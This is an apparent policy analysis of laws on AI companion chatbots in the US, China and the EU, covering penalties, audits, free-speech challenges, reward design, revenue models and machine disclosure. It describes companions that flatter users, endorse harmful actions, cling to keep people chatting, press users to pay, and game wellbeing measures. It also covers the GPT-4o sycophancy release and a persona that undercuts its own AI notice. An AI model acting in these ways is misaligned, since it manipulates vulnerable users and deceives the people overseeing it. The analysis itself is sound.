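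| China's Interim Measures | Covered | Unclear; depends on emotional interaction | Unclear; depends on emotional interaction | Excluded |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure duty and manipulation ban | Disclosure duty and manipulation ban | Manipulation ban; disclosure unless obvious | Disclosure duty and manipulation ban |

Suppose a shop uses a general model for customer service and instructs it to discuss only deliveries. If a teenager can persuade the bot to discuss a break-up, it can respond outside its purpose, and in New York the shop may lose its exemption. Because the exemption depends on what the bot cannot do, the shop has to test the bot, and the instruction alone is poor evidence of its limits.

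### Dates, penalties and who may sue

| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Main penalties | Who may bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Adam's Law | Main duties 1 July 2027; first audits due by 1 January 2029 | Under-18s | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents, for actual damages |
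| New York's 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | All users | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |
| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Up to $25,000 per violation; repayment of profits; destruction of data and algorithms | Attorney general |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users, with extra duties to minors | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act | Attorney general; injured people |
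| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | All users, with extra duties to minors | Damages, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation | Injured people |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra duties to minors and elderly people | Fines up to RMB 200,000 (about $30,000); suspension of the service | Regulators |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban 2 February 2025; disclosure 2 August 2026 | Everyone | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for manipulation; €15 million or 3% for disclosure failures | National authorities |

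The maximum penalties are hard to compare because they are calculated differently under each law. Suppose an operator negligently breaks a rule for 2,000 children in each place. California could seek up to $10 million, at $5,000 a child. New York could seek $50 million if a court counted one violation per child, and far more if it counted every prohibited message. The act doesn't specify which count applies. In China the largest fine would be about $30,000, but regulators can also suspend the service, which is a bigger threat to a company with millions of subscribers.

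S9051B's restrictions for minors also apply to adults who have not gone through an age check. The act defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which on its own would give operators a reason not to ask users' ages. But it also requires operators to use an approved method to establish that a user is not a covered minor before offering that user any of the prohibited features.

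The bill changed considerably before it reached Hochul. The New York State Senate's original version of January 2026 would have let injured people sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves, courts would have had to presume that it contributed to the injury unless the defendant showed otherwise. The original also classed a chatbot's calling itself "I" as an unsafe feature. The version that passed dropped these provisions but made one rule stricter. The signed act restricts flattery of any kind, whereas the original restricted it only when it took priority over the user's safety.

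The New York law's start date may not be final. The signed text, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) all give 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June instead, and noticed that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memorandum. Operators should read this memorandum, because New York governors often use them to record changes that the legislature has agreed to pass in its next session. The January date stands unless the legislature passes such a change.

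In California, operators' specific duties to known minors appear likely to lapse for the first six months of 2027. For users the operator knows to be minors, SB 243 requires a notice that they are talking to AI, a reminder at least every three hours and measures against sexual content. The text of Adam's Law published by CalMatters (2026) deletes those duties and replaces them with a much longer list that becomes operative on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no delayed date, and an ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes.

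The rest of SB 243 would continue to apply, including its crisis protocol and the right of injured users to sue. The section of Adam's Law on determining users' ages also has no delayed date, so an operator may have to identify which users are children in January but not have to provide the new protections until July. Another bill, SB 300, would amend the same section of SB 243 and could change this result if it became law. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* shows it with the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026. The simplest course for an operator is to keep the existing notices and reminders on until the new duties begin.

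### Risk assessments, audits and app-store checks

From July 2027, an operator that admits children must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new companion in California or substantially changes an existing one. Adam's Law lists the harms to assess: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarise its test results for each harm, describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it relied on public benchmarks alone, it must explain why. This is sensible because a developer can train a model to pass a published test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found, and keep a record of them.

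California does not require the operator to send this assessment to the state before launch, but it does require independent audits. A companion already on the market needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one released after that date needs an audit before its release. Further audits are required every two years, and before any substantial change that would increase the risk to children according to the operator's own assessment. The operator must send a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days of receiving the audit, and the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. The operator must also publish a high-level summary.

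The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. The deadlines are the same in both. The version that applies without AB 1405 sets detailed rules on independence: the auditor may have no financial interest in the operator, the fee may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must certify the findings under penalty of perjury. An operator needs to know which version applies when choosing an auditor.

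Until 2032, the audit requirement does not apply to an operator whose gross revenue in the previous year was below $500 million. Start-ups had complained about cost, and an analysis by the California State Assembly records an objection from the American Innovators Network that the bill would burden them disproportionately. The largest general-purpose assistants, where most companion use happens, are still subject to audit. However, the revenue threshold probably exempts most dedicated romance and friendship apps, where users report the closest bonds. An operator that excludes children avoids both the assessment and the audit, though it must still determine users' ages and describe publicly how it does so.

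In China, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and file the report with the provincial cyberspace administration before it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one. It must do so again after a major technical change, when a risk to national security or the public interest appears, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly-user threshold is low. Just Security estimates that Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, has about 345 million monthly users, so a service with 0.03% of that audience would reach it.

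The report covers safety measures, training data, the handling of crises and complaints, protections for minors and elderly people, and how many people use the service and for how long. Officials review the reports every year and can order a new assessment if a provider skipped one. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though the rule bars providers from inducing it. Dependence would show up only indirectly, for example in figures on hours of use, so a provider could file a complete report without having measured the harm that prompted the rule.

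App stores do some of the enforcement. They must verify a companion app's assessment and filings before listing it, and must act on violations they discover, removing the app if necessary. This lets regulators supervise a few large companies instead of thousands of small ones. It works less well for companions that people use through a website, because no app store checks them.

### Acting before launch or after harm

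Most American rules rely on liability. Once a companion launches, a prosecutor or an injured user may take its operator to court for breaking the law. Just Security argues that this can leave deeper harm undetected until a family is already suing. It recommends that the United States treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults as well as children, with design requirements that apply in advance.

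The evidence on dependence supports part of that argument. Courts are good at dealing with an identifiable injury to an identifiable person, but much of the harm that researchers suspect consists of small effects on many people. No single participant in Kirk and colleagues' trial could have proved that the model's warmth made her want the chatbot more while liking it less. Adam's Law makes such a case harder still, because a child who sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. A regulator could detect these small effects by looking at a whole population of users.

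Checks before launch can't detect the effects of long-term use. In an afternoon, a tester can catch a companion that pleads or flatters, but can't observe what six months of using it does to someone's friendships. Repeating the assessment when the product reaches set numbers of users helps, provided the operator collects the right data in the meantime.

Vague rules set in advance can also cause harm quickly. As China's deadline approached, Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, gave about ten days' notice that they would shut down the personas their users had built. Some of those personas imitated dead relatives. Smaller apps kept running, so people who moved to them may have ended up less protected than before. A narrower definition, or a period in which existing users could keep their companions while providers changed them, might have avoided some of this.

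Liability rules also differ in how much failure they tolerate. Adam's Law generally requires "reasonable measures" to prevent prohibited behaviour, so an operator can defend itself by showing careful testing and prompt repairs. S9051B covers features that produce a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction, and Brinsa cites the Future of Privacy Forum, which asks whether one unexpected reply could be enough for liability. Suppose a companion has a million conversations with minors and flatters the user in one of every 100,000. Those ten lapses could bring penalties of up to $250,000 if each counts as a violation. The company would then depend on the attorney general's discretion, which may favour a company with so good a record.

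In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memorandum against an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State objected to this strictness and to the private lawsuits the draft allowed. It asked the state to give the 2025 law time to work. Dropping the private lawsuits removed much of the financial risk for operators but left enforcement to a single office with many other duties. If that office does nothing, an injured New Yorker cannot sue under S9051B and must rely on older law, such as product liability.

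### Enforcement so far

The largest American case to date also relies on older law. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of their consumer protection laws. Such laws prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices in general. They cover conduct that predates any companion statute, and they protect adults, whom the newest laws mostly leave out. But the states must persuade a court that particular designs were unfair or deceptive, whereas New York's attorney general will soon be able to cite a list of prohibited designs.

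Federal enforcement has produced much less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders were part of a study, which the FTC can conduct without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The companies' answers could still support a future case, but the inquiry has not yet required any company to change a product.

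Members of Congress have also introduced bills. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. H.R. 7757, a broader House package on children's online safety, includes duties for chatbots and would displace some state laws. Neither was law when New York acted in October 2026, and states continued to legislate without federal rules.

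Displacing state law in this way is called preemption, and Congress can do it by statute. Companies that prefer one national standard to a dozen state ones have reason to want it. Whether users would gain depends on the standard, since a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would leave them less protected. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, as Axios noted in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so this one relied on lawsuits against states, conditions on federal funding and a request for legislation. It proposed that the legislation spare state laws on child safety. Rules that protect adults, such as New York's 2025 law, are therefore more exposed to preemption than rules that protect children.

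### The free-speech challenge

Courts may do more than Congress to decide which of these rules survive, because the First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has said that S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. S9051B restricts outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. A homework helper that told a 16-year-old which of two poems it found more moving would violate it, though any textbook could print the same judgement. Protecting children doesn't automatically justify such a rule. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

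Vagueness makes the problem worse, because a company that can't tell what is illegal will remove more than the law requires. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her organisation gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or illegal flattery. Tech:NYC predicts that companies will respond by restricting tutoring and homework tools. Adults can also object, since they must pass an age check to get the full product. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but that case concerned material that states may keep from children, which does not obviously include speech such as a chatbot's opinion of a poem.

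Defenders reply that these laws regulate how a product works. They argue that a chatbot has no opinions or affections, so a rule against simulating them silences nobody, and that a company has no more right to build a product that manipulates children than one that burns them. In 2025 a federal judge hearing a family's suit against Character.AI declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies counter that their staff choose how the chatbot talks, as a novelist chooses what a character says, and that users have their own right to receive its output.

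Rules that can be stated without referring to what a companion's words convey should be the easiest to defend in court, because they look like rules about a product's functions. Examples are a one-hour limit on a child's session and bans on push notifications or on drawing on last month's conversations. Rules against false claims to be human do depend on meaning, but governments have long been allowed to prohibit deception in commerce, at least where the customer might really be misled. The ban on opinions can't be defended on either ground, since it depends on meaning and isn't limited to deception. New York's act calls everything on its list a "design feature", but it defines most of the features by the outputs they generate, and a court will disregard that label. If a court strikes down one part of the act, the rest stays in force, so the restriction on memory could survive even if the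 one on opinions does not.

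## Choosing what the companion is rewarded and paid for

Most of the new laws restrict particular replies, such as those that flatter a child. An operator affects far more replies by deciding how to score them in training, which version of the product to release and how to charge for it.

### How a score can favour the clinging reply

Developers can train a model on scores that combine many signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals for ChatGPT include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

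Suppose Mara writes to Theo late one evening, "I've got nobody to talk to tonight." The model drafts two replies. The plain one is "That sounds lonely. Ana's often up late, so you could try her, and we can chat if she doesn't answer." The clinging one is "You've got me. I was hoping you'd come. Stay up with me?" Trained raters give the plain reply 8 out of 10 for quality and the clinging reply 5. Going by past conversations, the operator expects the plain reply to lead to 4 more minutes of chat and the clinging reply to 24. (All these numbers are invented.)

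If the score is quality plus a weight *w* for each extra minute, the plain reply scores 8 + 4*w* and the clinging reply 5 + 24*w*. The clinging reply scores higher when 20*w* is greater than 3, or *w* is above 0.15. An operator that sets *w* at 0.1 will train Theo to mention Ana, but one that sets it at 0.2 will train Theo to ask Mara to stay up, though nobody at the company has asked for a clinging companion.

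If users give the quality score, the clinging reply can win with a much smaller weight. Someone in Mara's position might well give it 7.5, which would shrink the quality gap from 3 points to half a point. The clinging reply would then win at any weight above 0.025.

The table shows three ways of correcting the score.

| Scoring rule | Plain reply | Clinging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 8.0 | 5.0 |
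| Quality plus 0.10 per minute | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Quality plus 0.20 per minute | 8.8 | **9.8** |
| 0.20 per minute, minus 2 points for clinging | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 per minute, counting at most 10 minutes | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.20 per minute, plus twice the later change in wellbeing | 9.8 | 8.8 |

The penalty depends on software that can recognise clinging. If the software catches only two cases in five, the average penalty is 0.8 points and the clinging reply scores higher again, by 9.0 to 8.8. Training also tends to favour whatever clinging the software misses. For example, "It's so quiet here once you've gone" contains no request, but it could keep Mara online just as long.

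With a ten-minute cap, the clinging reply wins only if the weight is above 0.5. But if the cap applies to each conversation, three short visits still score higher than one long one, so Theo scores better by breaking off with "I'll tell you the rest tomorrow." Capping the minutes counted per week would fix this. An operator could also leave minutes out of the score. Operators usually include them because people abandon useless products, but a few minutes of use are enough to show whether that is happening.

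Only the wellbeing measure deals with the harm directly. The table assumes that over a month, wellbeing on a ten-point scale rises by half a point for users who get the plain style and falls by half a point for users who get the clinging style. An operator could not trace such a change to a single reply, so it would have to assign users at random to different versions of the companion and compare their wellbeing. Real differences are likely to be much smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 39,000 people in each group. OpenAI could easily recruit that many, but an app with 50,000 users could not.

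An operator can also make a wellbeing measure look good without helping anyone. A survey sent straight after a chat measures passing relief, and one sent only to current users leaves out people who quit in distress. A model trained on the answers might learn to influence them, perhaps by often reminding Mara how much happier she has been since they met. OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after withdrawing a flattering update. That is better than counting immediate thumbs-up ratings, but a woman who has stopped seeing her friends may be very satisfied with the companion that replaced them. Questions about her sleep, her friendships and whether she would like to use the app less would reveal more, especially if an outside researcher asked them.

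### Choosing the version that brings people back

A company that never trains its companion on engagement can still select for it through A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes the usual practice, in which a change reaches everyone only if the company's chosen metrics go up. Changing one line of a model's instructions can affect its answers to every question, so an update meant to tidy up formatting might also make the model slightly clingier, and pass the test for that reason. If a company accepted 50 changes and each raised return visits by 0.5%, visits would rise by 28%, although no single change would have looked worth investigating.

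OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users found it absurdly flattering. By OpenAI's own account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

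The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation into how OpenAI came to release the update. ChatGPT's managers had made daily and weekly return rates their main measures of success, and a version called HH did best in A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers released it.

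The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, good test results outweighed the judgement of people who had talked to the model. Neither account proves that user ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

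OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. It has since added a test and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. That promise matters most when the business is under pressure. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

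### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

Several effects of sycophancy appear after a single conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. People answering general requests for advice endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

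These two gaps appear to be the source of the study's best-known figure, that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than people do. If so, the 49% is a difference in percentage points. The figure covers users' actions in general, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) presented it to legislators as a measure of how often AI validates deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour. On a separate set of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former boss's signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47%, and Cheng and colleagues give no human rate for comparison. They counted only replies that clearly took a side, which a typical model did for about 1,430 of the statements. A typical model therefore explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the 6,560 statements, which is still worrying in a product that people turn to for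 advice.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, the sycophantic group felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute. Across the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to a sycophantic model.

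People also found it hard to notice the flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective. The models seldom told users they were "right". When one user asked about pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years, a model replied that the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Software that looked only for compliments would miss that reply. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery swayed people just as much in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one, so changing the tone doesn't help much either.

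The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. Apart from an analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, the results concern what people said, after a single session, they would do.

The endorsement rates describe models of GPT-4o's generation, which the leading developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the models on sale in December 2026. Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI added stricter safeguards to GPT-5, then brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, according to The Decoder. An operator choosing a model now should run Cheng and colleagues' prompts on it with the companion's persona switched on, since a persona described as "devoted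 to Mara" could undo the developer's safeguards. The operator could also try having the model begin its answers with "wait a minute", which Cheng's team found makes it more critical.

### What each way of charging encourages

A flat subscription gives an operator little reason to prolong conversations, because every extra hour adds computing costs but no revenue. The most profitable customers are those who keep paying but rarely use the service. The operator therefore has a reason to make cancelling hard, for example through emotionally loaded goodbyes.

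Most companion services combine free chat with subscriptions and charge for extras such as romantic content, voice or a more elaborate personality. Their income therefore depends on how much free users want the extras, and attached users want them most. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes companions that sent users unrequested audio messages they had to pay to hear, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time."

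Virtual gifts give operators a still stronger reason to exploit attachment, because the user is buying the companion's reaction. A companion that acts delighted when it gets a digital bouquet and sulky when it doesn't will probably sell more bouquets. Unlike subscriptions, gifts also have no monthly spending limit, so an operator could come to depend on a few people who spend far more than they can afford.

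Advertisers pay for users' time and for what the companion knows about them. Mara has told Theo that she sleeps badly, so Theo could recommend an advertiser's mattress in the voice of a friend. Muldoon and Parke expect companion services to move towards advertising, as Google and Facebook did. They note that Character.AI's 2023 pitch to investors left open brand partnerships and embedded content.

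Reliable revenue figures are scarce. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earned about $0.03 in subscriptions per hour of use, and could earn five times that with social media's advertising methods. At $0.15 an hour, the clinging reply's 20 extra minutes would bring in 5 cents. If a million users each received one such reply a night, that would come to about $18 million a year. A service funded only by flat subscriptions would earn nothing directly from those minutes.

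Muldoon and Parke also repeat a consultancy's forecast that the companion market will be worth $141 billion by 2030. Even at Ark's higher estimate of revenue per hour, reaching that figure would take about 940 billion hours of use a year, or more than 100 hours for every person alive. Either companions will earn far more per hour than Ark expected, or the forecast is much too high.

### Cruel companionship, and whether manipulated customers leave

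Muldoon and Parke take their title from "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises a good life but prevents it. In cruel companionship, a lonely person seeks connection from a product that can't return it, and the operator earns more the longer the person keeps seeking it. The operator alone controls the companion, and can change its personality or start charging for a feature after the user has become attached, when refusing to pay means losing someone they love.

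Muldoon and Parke's argument is more convincing about companies' incentives than about the effects on users. A company can profit from recurring loneliness without prolonging it, just as a restaurant profits from recurring hunger. Showing that companions keep people lonely would require evidence of lasting harm, and trials so far have found little average change in loneliness. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that when users value a service, the company's interests can partly align with theirs, and that the harmful pattern doesn't affect every user. They exclude general-purpose assistants because the financial incentives differ, but the managers of ChatGPT, one such assistant, were also tracking return visits.

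One objection is that manipulation drives customers away, so a company that wants to last will avoid it. The GPT-4o episode offers some support for this. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that replies that earned a quick thumbs-up left users dissatisfied over time, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Replika users have complained too. Muldoon and Parke cite a study that found about 800 Google Play reviews reporting unsolicited sexual content, with companions ignoring requests to stop.

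But customers can punish only the flattery they notice. People mocked the GPT-4o update because it was so effusive. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, participants could not tell the flattering model from the more critical one, and they preferred to return to the flattering one. Retention figures also hide the people who most need protection. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and an operator that counts return visits would record them as satisfied customers. Competition may therefore get rid of obvious flattery while rewarding the kind that users mistake for good advice.

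### Legal limits on flattery, selling and advertising

New York's S9051B and California's Adam's Law both restrict flattery of children. New York bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy". Adam's Law, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". In California, a maths tutor can tell a 12-year-old "Well done, that's a neat solution", but should not call her a genius for adding two fractions. Even the first remark carries some risk in New York, because S9051B defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy".

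California's wording covers praise, but the flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured was approval of what someone had done. A chatbot can calmly tell a 15-year-old he was right to humiliate his friend without praising him. A June 2026 draft came closer to covering this kind of approval. It defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Prosecutors would have needed evidence of the operator's aims or of how the replies affected usage, which may be why legislators chose wording that anyone can apply by reading a transcript. A court could still read New York's undefined term "sycophancy" to cover a calm endorsement.

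New York also prohibits outputs that optimise engagement in ways that "supersede" the companion's safety guardrails. Operators may therefore still train for engagement. The New York State Senate's text does not say what the guardrails must be, so this prohibition does little to restrict an operator that has built few of them. The act's other prohibitions still apply.

Adam's Law is more specific about purchases. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from asking a child for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A message such as "Renew by Friday or you'll lose me" breaks that rule, but a menu that lists a new voice for $4.99 does not. The locked audio message is a less clear case because it sells closeness without threatening to take any away. New York's act doesn't mention purchases, but its ban on emotional appeals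 would cover a companion that begs a child to upgrade.

A family may have trouble recovering money spent on a companion. Under Adam's Law, a child who sues over a financial loss must claim more than $1,000, so a girl who spends $40 a month to keep her companion would need more than two years of payments to qualify. Public prosecutors can act sooner because this minimum doesn't apply to them.

The final version of Adam's Law permits labelled advertisements in a child's chats, based on the child's age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods or services expressed in that session. The June draft would have required measures to keep product advertisements out of those chats altogether. Under the final version, a boy who says he wants running shoes can see an advertisement for them, but an operator may not target him with protein powder because he has confided that he hates his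 body, or use what he says to build a profile. The law also bars operators from selling children's personal information and from using it for most purposes beyond running the service. Whether that lets an operator use children's chats to train a more engaging companion is debatable.

Adults have less protection. In California, an operator must give every user the child protections unless it determines users' ages, in which case it can remove them for adults. Eight states are suing OpenAI under general consumer law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend longer with it. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT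 Harms Teens* (2026). The states will need internal records to show why OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable, because transcripts can show only that it was.

### Should operators disclose what they optimise for?

Neither New York's act nor Adam's Law requires an operator to tell the public how it scores replies or which metrics it uses to decide on a release. California's auditors may see any documents they reasonably need, which could include reward weights and test results, but the public gets only a high-level summary. The June draft would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data, but legislators dropped that provision.

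Disclosing what a companion is rewarded and paid for would help testers anticipate problems before they appear in transcripts. A tester can read a thousand conversations without finding the one in which Theo clings, but a tester who knows that the reward rule gives 0.20 points a minute can predict that such conversations will become more common. Disclosure would also help people who pay for a companion, because they can't tell from the conversation whether its advice to stay in tonight serves them or an advertiser.

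Companies can fairly object that the exact weights of their reward signals are trade secrets and change with every update. A published list of signals might also reassure people when it shouldn't. "User satisfaction" sounds harmless, and so did each of the changes that together made GPT-4o sycophantic. People might have learned less from a list of that update's reward signals than from hearing that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. According to an excerpt from The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company had not studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before a project that began in 2024.

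A workable duty would require operators to disclose some information to the public and more to auditors in confidence. Operators would tell the public whether minutes, return visits or user ratings affect training or releases, whether they earn money from advertising or in-chat purchases, and which harms they test for before a release. This disclosure would fit on one page and reveal no formula. Auditors would also see how much weight each measure gets, the results of A/B tests and any staff warnings that managers overruled. They could then tell when a company had released a version because people came back to it, against the advice of staff who had talked to it.

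## Disclosing that the companion is a machine

The main companion laws all require operators to disclose, in at least some circumstances, that a companion is a machine, though operators rarely have to disclose how they score its replies. Operators must still choose when to give the notice, how often to repeat it, how to word it, whether the app or the persona delivers it, and how the persona answers "Are you real?" These choices matter more now that people meet chatbots on phone lines and in messaging apps, where they would normally expect a person.

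### When to give the notice

California's SB 243 requires a notice only when the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human. The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", but the law does not specify its form, as ZwillGen notes in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025). A user who has chosen a companion's hair colour and personality can hardly think it is human, so the operator of a clearly labelled app may owe adults no notice.

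Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also waives disclosure where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. Otherwise, people must be told clearly by their first interaction, but the article doesn't require reminders. European Commission guidelines can explain what counts as obvious, but they don't bind the courts and can't add a reminder requirement. Operators could raise similar arguments in Maine, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion*. These exceptions spare people pointless labels, but they also excuse many dedicated companion apps from disclosure.

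A reasonable-person test can miss the people most likely to be confused. Suppose a daughter installs a voice companion for her 84-year-old father, who has early dementia and comes to believe that a young man calls him every evening. If the app would not mislead a reasonable person, SB 243 doesn't require the operator to tell him it is a machine.

New York's 2025 law covers every user. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to give notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. The operator must therefore notify someone who has ten short chats a day only once a day.

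China also requires providers to take effective measures to tell all users that they are dealing with AI and not a natural person, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the Interim Measures. If a provider detects signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind the user that AI generates the content, using a pop-up or something equally noticeable. The draft also required these pop-ups at first use and whenever a user logged back in, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, but the final article doesn't list those occasions. The pop-up requirement now depends on signs of dependence rather than set occasions, so it works only if providers can detect those signs.

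SB 243 requires a notice and a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, whether or not the chatbot might mislead them. These requirements appear to lapse in January 2027. From July, Adam's Law requires operators to give a notice and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions", but doesn't say how often. Repeating it every three hours would be a poor choice, because the law's default settings end a child's session after one hour, before the first repeat.

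### The words, and who delivers them

New York's enacted law requires operators to state only that the user is not communicating with a human, and leaves the rest to the operator. An earlier bill published by the New York State Senate would have prescribed the wording. It required operators to state, aloud or in large bold capitals, that the companion was a computer program, was not a human being and could not feel human emotion. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* mistakenly presents much of this bill's requirement as current law.

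*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends a fuller disclosure in systems that encourage people to confide, telling them that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings or experience, and cannot replace human care. The added claims address mistakes that attached users may actually make, since few of them think a human is typing. But each added claim is easier to dispute, and a person who has felt better after every chat may dismiss the whole notice because it says the chatbot cannot replace human care. On the day the Chinese rules took effect, the legal scholar Liu Xiaochun suggested to Xinhua a much shorter reminder for users who had begun to confuse relationships with AI and relationships with people: "This is a machine, not a real person."

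A notice should be specific enough to correct the mistake a user might make. "AI can make mistakes" warns about accuracy but doesn't make clear whether a person is involved. "A computer program writes these replies" is better. "Nobody sees this conversation" could be false, because an operator's staff may review chats.

Adam's Law requires notices for children to use language and a format suited to them. An operator could test this by showing the notice to a group of nine-year-olds, letting them chat for ten minutes, and then asking who they had been talking to. If several name the character and describe where he lives, the wording has failed, even if adults find it clear.

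It is harder to decide whether the app or the persona should give the notice. A banner at the top of the screen stays separate from the character, but people soon stop noticing it, and during a voice call the phone may be in a pocket. New York accepts a notice given "verbally or in writing", though an operator would struggle to argue that a banner on a locked phone is conspicuous. If the persona speaks the notice, the user will hear it, but in the voice they have grown fond of. Theo could meet the duty by telling Mara, "They make me say I'm an AI," and then undo the disclosure by adding, "You and I know what this is."

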